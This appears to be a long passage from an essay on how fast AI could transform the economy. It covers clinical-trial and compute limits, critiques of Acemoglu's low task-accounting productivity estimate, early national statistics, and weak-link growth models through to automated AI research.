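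| 3 | Does it work, and with what side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

The phases take two to seven years in total, not counting the gaps between them or the regulator's review. Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only about 6% of the drugs that enter the first phase get through the third.

Part of this delay is biological. If a drug is meant to slow dementia, researchers have to wait until the untreated patients have measurably declined. Another part depends on how well the drug works. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei argues that medical trials in general are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and it takes a lot of careful measurement to detect their effects.

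His best example is the Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main phase of their trial in late July 2020, aiming to enrol tens of thousands of volunteers. By November 170 of them had fallen ill, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Vaccines clearly don't have to take as many years as they usually do. But the trial finished quickly because the virus was infecting people everywhere, governments were paying and the vaccine's effect was very large. A trial of a vaccine for a rare disease would take much longer to reach 170 cases, however clever its designers were.

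AI can help drug development a good deal even though trials must still wait for illnesses to run their course. It can find suitable patients, write the paperwork and, above all, choose better drugs to test. If better choices raised the success rate of each phase to 80%, about half of all drugs would get through instead of 6%. The same number of trials would yield eight times as many medicines, although each would take as long as before. The length of trials therefore mainly limits how soon medicine can improve, though people often treat it as a limit on how much it can improve.

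The rules for trials could also change. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a real bottleneck but say the analysis should start there. They want to know what prevents researchers from doing more testing in computer simulations, and how regulators might work differently. Simulation is limited too, because researchers can only find out whether a simulated patient responds like a real one by comparing it with real patients. It will probably take longest to replace human trials for the diseases that biologists understand least.

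### Chips, electricity and money

Developing AI also requires physical resources. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked whether the computation used to train leading models could keep growing fourfold a year. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest limit, since such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. Their central estimate for chip production allowed a run more than four times as large. Companies would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

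Large technology companies have been willing to fund AI's growth. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $740 billion between them in 2026, and Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Their spending cannot keep growing by 80% a year, because four more years of that would bring it to about $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current annual US output. The Next Web reports that the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Investors could keep funding it for a while if AI's revenue grew as fast as its costs, so the supply of capital depends on how quickly customers adopt AI.

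Power stations and grids take longer to build than data centres. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about double their 2025 level, with AI facilities accounting for around three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the projection, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and some will never be built. Waits for grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and electrical equipment are slowing construction. Even so, AI's share of the projected increase equals about 44 gigawatts of continuous power, enough for Epoch's 6-gigawatt training run several times over, although most of it will probably go to serving customers.

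Today's building speed is a poor guide to how fast building could go. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. It brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, and local residents objected to the pollution. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944, when the government was paying almost regardless of cost. Construction of chip factories is harder to speed up. TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already allowed for faster building when they gave growth in chips and power a 46% probability.

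The physical limits become much more serious after 2030. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would require a training run 256 times as large as Epoch's. Even if chips and training methods became ten times as energy-efficient by then, the run would need about 150 gigawatts, nearly a third of average US electricity consumption today. Better algorithms could keep AI improving, but growth in raw computation would almost certainly have to slow. That is a good reason to expect slower progress in the 2030s, unless systems trained before then have already changed how quickly people can build things.

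### Work that can change without waiting

Slow robots or slow trials would hold back an AI transformation only if it depended on them, and a lot of work doesn't. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46% of all wages. An AI able to do all of them could do the work that earns nearly half of the country's wages without robots. Not all physical jobs have to wait for robots either. A worker with a camera and an earpiece can follow an AI's instructions, and training people is quicker than building machines with hands, though nobody yet knows how much skilled work people could do this way.

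A sceptic who accepts these figures must also assume that automating remote work would not be transformative on its own. That may be true, since a building needs bricklayers as well as architects, and economists' growth models differ widely on how far plentiful office work can make up for scarce physical work. But it is a claim about the economy, which evidence about robots' dexterity cannot establish.

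Sceptics also have a good reply: much remote work exists to serve physical work. A new molecule or aircraft design is of little use until someone has tested it, and the test takes as long as it did before. If a drug needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials, cutting the research to a single day still leaves six years. Mathematicians and programmers avoided this delay in 2026 because a computer could check their results immediately. A chemist with a thousand promising molecules still has to test them in a laboratory, and may just have a longer queue. AI can shorten the queue by picking the most informative tests, but it cannot replace testing where nobody understands the system well enough to predict the results.

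Testing delays results but doesn't necessarily reduce the rate at which they later arrive. If AI designs a hundred good drugs in 2027 and their trials take six years, patients get them in 2033, and the drugs designed in 2028 follow a year later, as long as there are enough clinics to run the trials. A six-year wait makes a medical transformation by 2030 very unlikely, but it leaves time for three rounds of trials by 2045, each building on the results of the previous one.

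## Productivity estimates that hold AI at its present abilities: Acemoglu and others

If AI takes over much office work before robots and laboratories catch up, its effect on the economy depends on what that work costs and how much of the cost AI can save. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known estimate of this effect. He released it as a working paper in spring 2024 and in final form as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years.

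Many other economists use the same method, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". The forecasts Haskel and Corrado cite, most of them made this way, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. Since the methods are similar, this almost thirtyfold difference must come mostly from the inputs.

### Seventy-one cents in every hundred dollars

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. For small improvements it gives

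TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $100 on making its output, $10 of it on one task, and AI cuts the cost of that task by 20%. The same output now costs $98. The economy can use the other $2 to make something else, so TFP rises by about 2%. Even a technology that makes a task almost free therefore adds little to TFP if that task was only 0.5% of costs.

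Acemoglu needed a figure for each part of the formula. He estimated that tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of them:

19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP

In those tasks he expected AI to save 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost of exposed work, and the rest goes on things like buildings and equipment, which he assumed AI would not make cheaper:

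27% × 57% = 15.4%

The gain over ten years is then

4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%

A gain of 0.71% is 71 cents for every $100 of output. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen warned readers that this was the total for the decade, or about 0.07% a year. He thought 0.71% would have been plausible as an annual figure.

In the published version the gain is 0.66%, which implies a cost saving of about 14.4%. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments studied tasks that are easy to learn and whose results are easy to judge, such as solving a customer's problem. Many of the tasks AI would take on later depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Accounting for them lowers the estimate to 0.53%, about the same reduction as if a quarter of the affected tasks saved only a quarter as much as the rest.

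GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms invest more when their investments become more productive. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, an interview with Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), puts the GDP gain at 1% to 1.5%, or roughly $340 billion to $500 billion a year for the United States by the end of the decade. Acemoglu has said that nobody should belittle even half a percent, but the gain is far smaller than an industrial revolution would bring.

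### A forecast for 2034 with inputs from 2023

The first input, the exposed share of GDP, comes from an index that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it.

Acemoglu seems to have misread this index. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, explains that Eloundou and colleagues also gave the five groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu mistook these scores for percentages. He wanted to count every task of which AI could do more than half, so he left out the middle group, which had a score of exactly 0.5. His 19.9% therefore covers only tasks of which AI could do at least 90%. When Arnon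 includes the middle group and uses the original percentages, the exposed share is 40%. That change alone would double Acemoglu's estimate, without assuming that AI improves.

The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues' 2024 study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They compared the cost of vision systems with the wages those systems would save, and found that at current costs American firms would profit from using them in 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied this figure to a different technology and to the entire following decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out in *AI and Growth* that this amounts to assuming AI gets no cheaper for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had also modelled falling costs. Aghion and Bunel read those scenarios as showing that the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80%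 if they halve every year.

The 27% saving is the average result of two experiments with early chatbots. In one, people using ChatGPT did writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive. Aghion and Bunel note that this gain was 14% in the first month but settled at about 25% after three. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because the task was very narrow. Leaving it out was reasonable, but including it and using the later customer service figure raises the average to 40%.

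Acemoglu's forecast for 2034 is therefore an estimate of what would happen if firms spent ten years adopting the AI of about 2023. Low forecasts commonly make this assumption. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe that such forecasts consider only recent models such as GPT-4, and that most economists, unlike many AI researchers, do not expect AGI. They also argue that pursuing economic growth makes AI more dangerous, so they are hardly AI enthusiasts.

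### What happens when the inputs change

The same formula can give a much larger result without extreme assumptions. Suppose that by 2034 AI is cheap enough to be worth using in 60% of exposed tasks, and good enough to save half the labour cost in each. The total saving per task is then 50% × 57% = 28.5%.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
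|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.71% |
| With Arnon's exposed share | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| With cheaper and better AI | 19.9% | 60% | 50% | 3.4% |
| With both changes | 40% | 60% | 50% | 6.8% |

The last three rows are illustrations rather than forecasts, and show how strongly the result depends on whether AI improves. The figure in the bottom row is nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate, even though AI in that scenario is used for less than a quarter of the economy's work and saves only half the labour in it.

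Even so, 6.8% over ten years is only about 0.66 points a year. It would raise American productivity growth from roughly 2% to 2.7%, which would be welcome but not a second industrial revolution. The formula doesn't work for the far larger changes that a transformation would require.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. At 0.71% the error is trivial. But suppose AI cut 90% of the cost of tasks that make up half the economy. The simple multiplication gives a gain of 45%. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, each unit of output costs 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of what it did before, so productivity rises by

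1 / 0.55 − 1 = 82%

If people instead use so much more of the cheap tasks that spending on them keeps its share of the total, the gain is

1 / 0.1^0.5 − 1 = 216%

AI's effect on productivity depends on how far plentiful work can make up for scarce work. That is a question for growth models in which AI's abilities keep rising, and task accounting cannot settle it. Task accounting works only if the changes are small, so a small estimate from it is poor evidence against a transformation.

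### New products, better machines and science

Acemoglu's model includes four ways for AI to raise productivity. AI can do tasks that people do now, help people do them, make machines better at tasks they already do, or create new tasks. His headline figure counts only the first two.

Acemoglu left out improvements to machines at tasks they already do, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2024, but it fits less well now that general-purpose models can control robot arms and port large programs from one language to another.

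His calculation includes only harmful new tasks, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. He estimated that these might raise GDP by 2% while reducing people's welfare by 0.72%. This is a useful reminder that GDP can rise while people become worse off, but leaving out beneficial new tasks biases the estimate downwards. Acemoglu thinks those beneficial tasks matter a great deal. He told Lichtenberg that AI which lets workers do things they could not do before would be "the real pathway to true human complementarity".

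Faster science is probably the most important omission. Acemoglu accepted that AI might change how research is done, but wrote that "large-scale advances of this sort do not seem likely" within ten years. Two years later, Federal Reserve staff economists write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development directly. One of their examples is the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

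Still, mathematical proofs do not make factories more productive, and drugs that AI designs in the late 2020s may be in trials for most of the time until 2034. Acemoglu's omission is therefore easier to defend for medicine than for software and chip design, where engineers can test an idea and put it to use within months.

Aghion and Bunel also exclude AI's effect on the production of ideas, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. An earlier forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, summarised in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), suggests how much this omission could matter. They started with task accounting. If cognitive work is 60% of the economy and AI makes it 30% more productive, output rises by 18% over ten years. They then assumed, without measuring it, that faster innovation would also add one percentage point to growth every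 year. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI. Acemoglu, in effect, also made an assumption about the contribution from faster innovation, which he set at zero.

### Other estimates built the same way

Aghion and Bunel used exactly Acemoglu's formula and changed three of the inputs:

60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year

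This happens to match the bottom row of the table above, because 40%, 60% and 50% appear in both, in a different order. So two economists can agree on the total while disagreeing about every step. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest figures they found in the literature for each input. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range because he chose a figure at or near the lowest available for each input.

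| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating or adopted | Saving in those tasks | Extra TFP growth a year | Future improvement in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 points | None |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 points | Lower cost only |
| OECD, 2024 | Varies by sector | Varies by scenario | 30% of cost | 0.25 to 0.6 points | Saving stays at 30% |
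| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% over decades | About 0.15 points to 2035 | Gradual |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Tasks seen in Claude conversations | All of them | 80% of time | 1.1 points | None, and openly so |

The OECD's estimate, by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, also includes how gains in one industry lower costs in others. It accounts for an opposing effect too, in which industries with slower productivity growth take up a larger share of spending as AI makes some services cheaper, lowering average growth. The same team later covered the other G7 countries. According to SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, they project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries with high exposure to AI, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries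 such as Italy and Japan.

Arnon does allow AI to improve, but slowly. His projection reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, when AI saves 40% of labour costs in the tasks it affects. The 2023 experiment with ChatGPT had already found a gain of that size in writing. Arnon urges considerable caution because the projection leaves out new products, changes in quality and any effect on innovation.

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated time savings differently, by having Claude read 100,000 conversations and judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that people finished 80% faster with AI. Spread across the economy over ten years, these savings would add 1.8% a year to labour productivity and 1.1% a year to TFP. The researchers state plainly that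 the calculation assumes AI stays the same for ten years, that it isn't a prediction, and that better models could bring larger gains.

Assuming that AI's abilities stay the same therefore does not by itself produce a low estimate. Anthropic's annual figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's, mostly because of the size of the time savings. Anthropic's researchers measured savings in logarithms, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of ln 5, or 161%. This measure is generous if other work becomes a bottleneck, as they acknowledge it might.

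The figure may also be too high for other reasons. Anthropic sells Claude and used Claude to make the estimates. The study also could not measure the time people spend checking and correcting the results outside the conversation. In a separate test on software tasks, Claude's estimates tracked the actual times almost as well as the developers' own did (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but ranking tasks by length is easier than estimating how much time AI saved. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 Anthropic cut its productivity estimate by about half after accounting for the tasks at which Claude fails.

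Some official forecasts remain close to Acemoglu's. The American think tank Third Way reports that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. International Monetary Fund economists, who estimated a gain of about 1% for Europe, looked only five years ahead. According to Cunningham, they did so because the method cannot capture transformations that take longer. This seems a sensible way to use task accounting, since the assumption that AI's abilities stay much the same is more plausible over a short period.

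### Acemoglu's answer

In June 2026 Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. He said most research on AI's productivity overstates the gains because it studies easy, well-defined tasks, and that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out a small saving. He thinks large gains from automation are possible but would need "something close to AGI", which he does not think is near. He argues that present models cannot sense the mood of a group or make connections across distant subjects, and that they fail where human judgement is most valuable.

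Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to remain well short of AGI, and he bases that expectation on abilities he thinks AI lacks. His productivity formula gives no further reason to expect this. Quoting the 0.66% figure as economic evidence that AI will not become very capable is circular, because limited capability is one of the calculation's assumptions.

Acemoglu's observations about present models have some support, including Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work. But he goes too far in tying large gains to AGI. A gain of 6.8% would be ten times his estimate, and it would require only AI that saves half the labour in a quarter of the economy's work, which is still far below AGI. His claim is more defensible if "large" means transformative.

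Slow adoption is a better defence of Acemoglu's forecast. If firms take most of a decade to reorganise their work around AI, even a much better model released in 2032 will do little for productivity by 2034, so leaving out later progress distorts the forecast less than it seems to. The strength of this defence depends on how AI reaches its users. A factory owner who wanted a better electric motor had to buy and install one, but a firm that already pays for an AI subscription may get the next model the week it comes out, in software its staff already use. Progress can then raise the savings in tasks where the firm has already adopted AI, even if the firm is slow to extend it to new ones.

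Cowen raised a different objection. He thinks much of AI's benefit will come from driving the least productive firms out of business (The Irish Times, 2024, from The New York Times). A calculation based on average savings within tasks misses this gain, because it comes from customers moving to better firms.

In the same article, Acemoglu said he would reconsider if AI tools could automate roughly 40% of a typical worker's tasks, a figure he then put at about 5%. Few forecasters commit to a number like this, and he deserves credit for it. However, the test needs a sharper definition of "can automate". Arnon estimates that AI could potentially do work that accounts for 40% of labour income, but expects firms to automate less than a quarter of that work. Some would say AI had already reached 40% when Acemoglu set the test, if the phrase refers to potential, but AI is probably still well short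 if it means tasks that firms can profitably hand over.

### What the national statistics show so far

AI has already raised American GDP, but mostly through construction and share prices. Spending on a data centre adds to demand whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which the building boom never happened. He found that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of that paid for imports, which do not count towards American GDP, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Share prices rose with the boom, making households richer and readier to spend, and including this effect brings the total to about 0.6%.

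A year earlier, Furman had produced a much more dramatic figure. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The two figures measure different things. The 92% compares one kind of spending with total growth. Furman warned at the time that it does not measure how much the economy would have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half the difference.

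Neither number can be used to test Acemoglu's forecast, which is about what workers and machines can produce. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimates.

Economists disagree about how fast productivity has been growing. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson, of Stanford, argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", in which firms start to profit from years of spending on new technology (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The Economist put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average, in an article that The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

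Labour productivity can also rise because people have more equipment or because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes these effects. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, but this measure grew by only 0.07%. The match with Acemoglu's annual figure is a coincidence, since the 0.07% includes every source of TFP growth and any of them could have offset a gain from AI. Still, such low growth makes a large boost from AI in that year unlikely.

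Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, also find only small effects on national productivity so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. But they consider large and lasting effects likely, because AI is improving fast, spreading widely and prompting other inventions. Their colleagues Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a technology usually improves first, is then broadly adopted, and only then produces measurable national gains. This sequence would lead one to expect small effects in 2026 even if large ones are coming.

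The record so far therefore counts against anyone who says that AI has already transformed productivity, but it can hardly separate Acemoglu's forecast from Aghion and Bunel's. Their estimates differ by about 0.6 points a year. If TFP growth varies by a percentage point from year to year for unrelated reasons, it would take about

(2 × 1 / 0.61)^2 ≈ 11 years

of data to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, which is longer than the period they cover. An extra 1.5 points a year, the figure Goldman Sachs gave in 2023 for the decade after widespread adoption, would stand out in about two years once it began. Economists can test the moderate forecasts sooner by measuring the inputs again, starting with the 23%. Svanberg and colleagues' comparison of costs and wages could be repeated for language models at 2026 prices, without waiting for the national accounts.

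## Growth models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Acemoglu's low estimate assumes that AI stays about as capable as it was in 2023. Other economists assume that AI improves without limit, until some work costs nothing, and still find that growth speeds up slowly. More capable AI alone cannot refute their argument, because they already assume unlimited improvement.

The argument starts from tasks that depend on one another. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were. Economists call such a part a weak link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) treated AI as perhaps the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity. They argued that growth will be limited by work that is essential but hard to improve, but that it could explode if AI fully automated both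 the production of goods and the discovery of ideas.

### When half of all tasks become free

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number saying how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If every task matters equally and y is the amount of each that gets done, total output is

Y = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, which gives

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

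Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, one each, so every y is 1 and output is 1. AI then does half the tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, so 1/y is zero for those tasks. If the 50 displaced workers stay idle, the average of 1/y falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If they join the other 50, each remaining task has two workers, the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples. If AI does 90% of the tasks instead, output rises to 10 when the displaced workers stay idle and to 100 when they move to the remaining tasks.

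| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks can raise total output only to a ceiling, but that ceiling can be very high. If people must always do 5% of tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 20 times today's output, even if no workers move into those tasks. American income per person would take about 150 years to grow that much at 2% a year, its average rate since 1870. A permanent weak link therefore doesn't rule out a transformation, and a forecast of slow growth also needs evidence that the economy will approach its ceiling slowly.

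### Two futures from Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti (2026) provide such evidence in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using American data since 1950. They set σ at 0.3, partly because estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ must be lower than that elasticity in their model. They also note that chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of an input that becomes abundant would then fall faster than its use grows.

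In one exercise they suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which earns about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity:

(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19

Output rises by less than a fifth if everything else stays the same, which means the former office workers do nothing. If they doubled the labour in the remaining human tasks, the gain would be 48%. If firms also doubled the capital in the tasks that machines already do, output would be 2.4 times its old level. Retraining accountants as electricians and building the extra equipment would take years, so the estimate of less than a fifth is more accurate for the first year than for the second decade.

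Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move. It also contains a feedback loop in which automation helps people find ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. They run it with two sets of numbers:

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people, per task | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
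| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Income can't become infinite, because some physical limit would stop growth first. But even in the model's fast case, income takes decades to reach infinity. In the slow case, whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years. This is a strength of the model, because forecasters don't have to guess which tasks people will still do in 2150 to forecast growth in 2050.

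The results have changed a little between versions. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth reaching 13% in the fast case and rising only from 2% to 3% in the slow case. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, stresses the delay instead. Both readings fit the model, but only the emphasis on delay sounds like a forecast that little will happen.

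### The automation rate that ChatGPT estimated

The slow forecast relies heavily on the share of human tasks that machines take over each year. No official statistics record this share, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. In an earlier version of the paper, they called this estimate the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate is half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum yearly gain of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and much of the historical account no longer holds.

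The rate also determines whether growth eventually explodes. In the model this happens when a measure of increasing returns, Φ, exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation in which 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity and 3% is the initial growth of total output:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%

At a rate of 1.7%, Φ is 0.98, just below the threshold. At 2%, Φ is 1.12, but growth would still accelerate slowly, so the next few decades would look much the same. At 4%, Φ is about 2.

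Jones and Tonetti describe their two futures as extremes and expect something in between. That expectation assumes that AI will not, at least at first, automate the whole economy faster than the computer industry automated itself. This may be true, since hospitals and building sites are harder to automate than chip factories. But the computer industry used machines built for particular jobs. The data, which end in 2023 at the latest, contain no close precedent for a general-purpose system that can learn many jobs.

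*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, makes the main objection to these models. It predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whatever tasks growth requires, including physical ones, and that the economy will be growing at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity of substitution (σ) stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That goes too far, because energy or land could become the scarce input instead, and σ would then determine how much the shortage limited growth. The 2030 date also requires robots to improve much faster than most of their record suggests. But the post is right that the central question is how soon machines can do the remaining human work.

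Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A shortage of teachers would hold down a measure of output that values teaching highly, but it would not directly stop automated factories from building more factories. Weak links like these could therefore keep measured growth modest while industrial or military power grew very quickly.

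### Does the elasticity stay the same?

The formula uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks and every degree of abundance. Economists estimate it from moderate changes, such as a machine becoming 20% cheaper, then apply it to a task that becomes free. Firms might adapt more to a change that large. An engineer with unlimited simulation could redesign a bridge to need half as many welders. Design would then be a better substitute for welding than economists estimated from past data. Substitution could also get harder once firms have made all the easy changes.

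Other economists have used much higher values. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett classified about 34% of tasks as doable remotely and considered what would happen if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000. Output rises about 300-fold with an optimistic elasticity of 10, but only 1.5 to 3 times with a pessimistic 0.5. Barnett inferred how well remote work substitutes for other work from the pandemic, when many people suddenly worked from home. But an elasticity far above 1 needs evidence that more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, for example that more sales meetings could make up for a shortage of bricklayers. The pandemic is poor evidence of this, because moving a sales meeting online only changes where someone does it.

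### Explosive growth with some tasks left over

The case for explosive growth begins with a different fact about human labour, which is that an economy cannot reinvest its output to make more workers. It can with AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that standard growth models then generally produce explosive growth. Twice as many machines and AI workers make about twice as much, and because they also find ideas, each of them becomes more productive as well. Every doubling of output thus takes less time than the last. If the first took ten years and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into

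10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 years

Erdil and Besiroglu also reviewed nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Their argument depends on AI being able to replace human labour broadly, so a sceptic can accept the mathematics but reply that a few tasks will always need people.

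That reply is weaker than it seems, because growth can be very fast without the last task ever being automated. Davidson and colleagues reached this result in 2026. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarise it, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The worked example shows why. With mobile workers, the ceiling on output is (1 / human share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ)), so it keeps rising as long as the human share keeps shrinking:

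| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Yearly growth of the ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Yearly growth of the ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% |
| 20% | 38% | 56% |

The first row is close to ordinary growth, which is why a model based on past automation predicts a future much like the past. In the third row, people would still do more than a third of their present tasks after ten years, but the ceiling on output would have risen 4.5-fold even at Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity. Output would lag behind that ceiling unless firms built machines quickly enough and displaced workers could do the remaining jobs. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, this growth must eventually end, though perhaps only after the economy has become much richer.

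### AI research as a production line

AI research is one area where automation might be this fast, and recursive self-improvement could then speed it up further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) supports this idea by noting that progress would slow dramatically if human researchers were ten times fewer or slower. With weak links, however, a large slowdown from losing researchers does not imply a large speedup from adding them. Suppose researchers and computing power are equally important and σ is 0.5. A tenth of the researchers would produce 18% as much research, but ten times as many would produce only 1.82 times as much.

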